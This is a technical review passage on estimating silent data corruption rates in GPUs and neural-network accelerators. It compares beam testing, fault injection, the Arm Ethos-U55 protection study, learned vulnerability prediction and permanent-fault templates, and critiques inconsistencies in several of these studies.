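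In a beam test, it is hard to catch an error right after the instruction that caused it, because checking after every instruction would take longer than the instructions themselves. The NVIDIA team wrote small programs that each repeat a single instruction type. The addition program calculates a Fibonacci series of about 45 additions and compares only the last number with the known answer. If they differ, it saves all the intermediate results, which show where the error began and which bits changed. The checks took less than a tenth of each program's running time.

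The formula that joins the two levels is

SDC rate = s × (f₁r₁q₁ + f₂r₂q₂ + … + fₙrₙqₙ)

where f is the share of a program's instructions that are of a given type, r the error rate of that type in the beam, q the probability that such an error silently corrupts the output, and s a scale factor for how quickly the program issues instructions. The full version has separate terms for errors of one bit, two bits and so on, because they can have different values of q.

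Suppose that 70% of a program's instructions are additions and 30% are multiplications, and that s is 1.5.

| | Additions | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Share of instructions | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Error rate in the beam (FIT) | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of silent corruption | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.35 | 1.20 |

The sum is 1.55, and the SDC rate is 1.5 × 1.55 = 2.325 FIT. Multiplications cause 77% of it, although they make up less than a third of the instructions.

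Using the beam data alone means assuming that every wrong result spoils the output. Both probabilities become 1, and the estimate rises to 1.5 × (7 + 6) = 19.5 FIT, more than eight times too high. For all 18 real programs in the study, the beam-only estimate was higher than the combined one, and for six of them it was more than ten times higher.

Injection alone gives a probability, which in the example is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 9.5%. This is not a failure rate, and it doesn't account for how heavily the program uses the chip. A program with the same 9.5% that issues instructions a tenth as quickly would have a failure rate of 0.23 FIT. The real programs issued between 0.13 and 3.85 instructions per cycle, a 30-fold range, and ranking by injection alone put two different programs among the five most vulnerable.

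### The two-level model against direct beam tests

The team measured the SDC rates of four of the 18 programs directly in the beam. All four estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the measurements. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because the intervals were wide, especially for the program with the lowest rate. The 18 programs were mostly scientific, and none was a modern neural network. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues later combined beam and injection data in a similar way, their predictions for two versions of YOLO were far off.

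The beam data are less precise than the injection data. The injection campaign had more than 115,000 runs and margins of error below three percentage points. The beam tests used one GPU for a little over 15 hours, and the proportions of different errors are consistent with very small counts, such as five wrong results for the integer multiply-add instruction. With only five events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the measured rate to 2.3 times as much. If the multiplications in the example had 2.3 times the measured error rate, the SDC rate would be about 4.7 FIT instead of 2.3, and running more injections would not correct the estimate.

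The beam results are also relevant to the usual fault model. The table shows how many bits were wrong in the results of four arithmetic instructions, scaled so that the total for integer multiply-add is 1.

| Instruction | One bit | Two bits | Three or more bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer addition | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Floating-point addition | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Integer multiply-add | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
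| Floating-point multiply-add | 0 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Neural networks use floating-point multiply-add more than any other operation, and all the errors observed in it changed at least two bits. Campaigns that inject only single-bit errors match these observations poorly, although too few errors were observed to rule out single-bit errors in this operation.

The estimate leaves out some parts of the chip. The formula covers only errors that affect one or two threads, which the team attributed to the instruction's own circuits. It omits errors that affect a whole group of 32 threads, which probably come from a flip in the stored instruction. These errors made up more than a quarter of the wrong results for floating-point multiply-add and more than half for integer multiply-add. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, random errors across a whole group were the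 most harmful kind, so the omission probably makes the estimates too low for neural networks.

The seven tested instruction types made up 49% of the instructions in the programs on average. The team extended the results to similar instructions, which raised the coverage to 80%, and counted the remaining 20% as never failing. Most crashes came from circuits that the formula leaves out, so the team did not consider the formula sufficient for estimating the crash rate.

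### Arm's Ethos-U55 and the cost of protection

In a 2024 study, Tyagi and colleagues used a hybrid estimate to decide which parts of Arm's Ethos-U55 to protect. The Ethos-U55 is a small commercial accelerator for embedded devices that comes in four sizes, with 32 to 256 multiply-accumulate units. For each of three networks, two image classifiers and a speech recogniser, they injected more than two million faults into the RTL design and compared each result with that of a fault-free run.

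They then split the chip into six blocks. For each block, they multiplied the raw probability of a flip by the number of places where one could occur and by the measured share of flips that caused an SDC, and added up the results. Engineers can use this sum to predict the effect of a protection without new injections. Duplicating a block and comparing the two copies reduces its term to zero. Replacing its flip-flops with hardened ones, which are less likely to flip, lowers the raw probability. Four options for each of six blocks give 4,096 possible designs for each size of accelerator, far too many for separate RTL campaigns.

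A block's area did not predict its vulnerability well. The unit that applies activation functions and the unit that directs the flow of data are almost the same size, but faults in the data-flow unit were much more harmful. Every design that met the target with the least overhead duplicated the data-flow unit and the decoder that unpacks the weights. Hardened flip-flops were enough for some of the other blocks in the smaller versions.

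The target was ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level. The study's abstract reports 38% extra chip area, compared with more than 100% for duplicating everything. However, the lowest figure in the results section for the speech network on a 16-nanometre process is 53%, and another passage describes an increase of 15% followed by a further 30%. All three add much less area than full duplication, but an engineer should know which design the 38% describes before planning on it.

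The abstract and introduction also state that the team validated its statistical tool against Arm silicon, but the study presents no silicon measurements, and the passages that name the tool, *Thales*, mention only validation against RTL injection. Validation against RTL injection is good evidence for the estimated effect of a flip, but not for how often flips occur in real chips.

The safety limit itself contains an inconsistency. Tyagi and colleagues give the accelerator a part of the 10 FIT budget in proportion to its area, which they put at 0.12 of the whole chip for the smallest version. This should give 1.2 FIT, but the study states 0.12 FIT. Its limit per run of the network, 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, matches 1.2 FIT and a run of 0.3 milliseconds:

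1.2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour × 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ hours = 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶

If 0.12 FIT were the right limit, designs that only just pass would exceed it by a factor of ten. The running time of 0.3 milliseconds is also doubtful, because ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiply-accumulates for a standard image, which would take 32 units at least 56 milliseconds at one gigahertz. The mistake cancels out if the team also used 0.3 milliseconds to calculate the accelerator's own failure rate. Otherwise, the limit is far too strict.

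Two omissions make the accelerator look safer than it is. The estimate leaves out crashes, on the grounds that they are easier to detect than silent errors, although a FIT budget has to cover them. Its raw rates also include only alpha particles, not neutrons. However, the estimate does include brief disturbances in logic gates, which most studies ignore, and assumes as a worst case that a flip-flop captures every one of them.

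The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the raw FIT rate, a single number taken from the literature. Tyagi and colleagues used 50 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops for a 16-nanometre process and 10 for a 7-nanometre one, whereas He and colleagues used 600 for NVDLA, taken from a study of alpha particles at 40 nanometres. With the 16-nanometre figure, NVDLA's 9.5 FIT for Yolo would become 0.8. With the 7-nanometre figure it would become 0.16, which is below the limit of 0.2, so the conclusion would reverse even if the results of all 46 million injections stayed the same.

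### Predicting vulnerability from a few injections

Machine learning offers another way to reduce the number of injections. Zhang, Itsuji and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Vulnerability of All Model Parameters in DNN*, injected faults into a small random sample of a network's weights and trained a model to predict the vulnerability of the others. They defined a weight's vulnerability as the average fall in accuracy when each of its bits flips in turn. The method has four steps:

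1. Pick some weights at random and measure their vulnerability by injection. In floating-point weights, flip only the exponent bits that hold 0, because flips elsewhere almost never reduced accuracy.
2. Describe each weight by its size, its gradient, the number of times the layer uses it, and the position of its layer in the network.
3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the sampled weights and test it on the other 30%.
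4. Add more weights until the predictions stop improving noticeably.

The team measured prediction quality by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every weight.

| Share of weights with injected faults | ResNet-18, 32-bit floating point | ResNet-18, 8-bit integers | YOLOv3-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
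| 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.57 | not tested |

The method worked well for ResNet-18 in floating point with faults injected into about 1,100 of its 11 million weights. Predicting from the gradient alone gave an R² between −3 and −6, much worse than guessing the average. For the 8-bit version, which uses a format common in accelerators, the method's predictions were poor at the same sample size and only moderate when 1% of the weights were sampled.

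Zhang and colleagues report that their method needs 1/3490 of the computation required to inject faults into every weight. This figure is for the floating-point network with 0.01% of its weights sampled. They calculated it from an assumed 0.002 seconds per run, which gives 0.21 hours for their method and 733 hours for exhaustive injection. The calculation uses 40 test images, but the ResNet-18 experiment used 1,280, so the real times would probably be longer and the ratio similar. By the same arithmetic, sampling 1% of the weights would take about 20 hours, a saving of less than 40-fold. The comparison with exhaustive injection also favors the method, since an engineer who wants only the network's average needs a few thousand random faults.

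The output is also hard to convert to FIT because it is an average loss of accuracy, not the share of decisions that changed. For ResNet-18, an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the top five, and the test images had only ten classes, so many wrong decisions did not lower the measured accuracy.

Random errors in the predicted vulnerabilities of individual weights largely cancel out in a total for the network, but a consistent bias does not. Random errors still matter when the predictions are used to choose which weights to protect, because each weight wrongly predicted to be harmless stays unprotected.

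TreeFI also trains a tree, but only to decide where to inject faults. It calculates failure rates from the injection results, so a badly fitted tree makes the estimate less precise but does not replace measurements with predictions. Bires and colleagues state that they aim only to reduce the number of injections for a given set of faults, not to test whether those faults are realistic.

### Recent work on permanent faults

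Some of the newest hybrid work starts from permanent defects. Tung and colleagues ran 63 small test programs on the gate-level model of a data-centre GPU and collected about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. From these they derived a template for injecting realistic errors into a network in software:

1. Choose the operation, the number format and the part of the GPU that holds the defect.
2. Divide the layer's output into blocks that match the GPU's groups of 32 threads, because the errors recur at regular intervals such as every 4, 8 or 16 values.
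3. For each corrupted position, draw the type of error from the measured distribution: zero, NaN, infinity or flipped bits.
4. For flipped bits, draw their number and positions from the measured distribution as well.

The measured distributions differ greatly from random single flips. Only 1% of the corrupted values were NaN or infinity, so a check for invalid numbers would catch few of them. Low-order bits flipped more often than high-order ones, and exponent bits flipped least of all. A defect in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one processor on the GPU, while a defect in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted far fewer values.

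This makes it important to choose the defect's location before drawing the errors. The pooled figures are based on the number of corrupted values, not the number of defects, so one control defect that corrupts an entire large output can outweigh thousands of subtle arithmetic defects. Drawing every error from the pooled distribution would simulate an average defect that may not exist on any chip.

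Tung and colleagues propose the template but do not estimate a failure rate. To estimate one, an engineer would need to know how often such defects arise and account for the faults that the team excluded before simulation. In one test program, checking whether the inputs could reach each fault cut the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507. If the excluded faults are harmless for that program, the share of faults that cause failures would be about 4.6 times as high among the remaining 1,507 as among all 6,925.

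Chai and colleagues' 2026 estimate for language models has the same form as NVIDIA's formula but uses no beam data, so it gives a probability rather than a FIT rate.

### What an engineer has to know about the chip

The methods differ in the information they require, which often decides which of them an engineer can use.

| Method | Knowledge of the chip | When it becomes usable |
|---|---|---|
| FIdelity | Data flow, types and number of flip-flops, idle times, raw fault rate | Early in the design, before RTL exists |
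| Two-level model | A finished chip, beam time, and a tool that injects faults into its instructions | After manufacture |
| Ethos-U55 study | Complete RTL design, area of each block, raw fault rate | Once the RTL design is ready |
| Learned prediction | Number format of the stored weights | Once the network is trained |
| Gate-level template | Complete gate-level design | Once the gate-level design is ready |

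Outsiders can rarely obtain the RTL or gate-level design of a commercial chip. The studies of the Ethos-U55 and the data-centre GPU both had the manufacturer's cooperation.

When an input is uncertain, He and colleagues suggest varying it to find the range of possible results. In the example with a million flip-flops, varying the activity from 40% to 80% gives a failure rate of 4 to 8 FIT. Keeping the activity at 60% and varying the raw rate from 50 to 600 FIT per megabyte gives 0.5 to 6 FIT. For that chip, a better measurement of the raw rate would narrow the estimate more than a more detailed analysis or another million injections.
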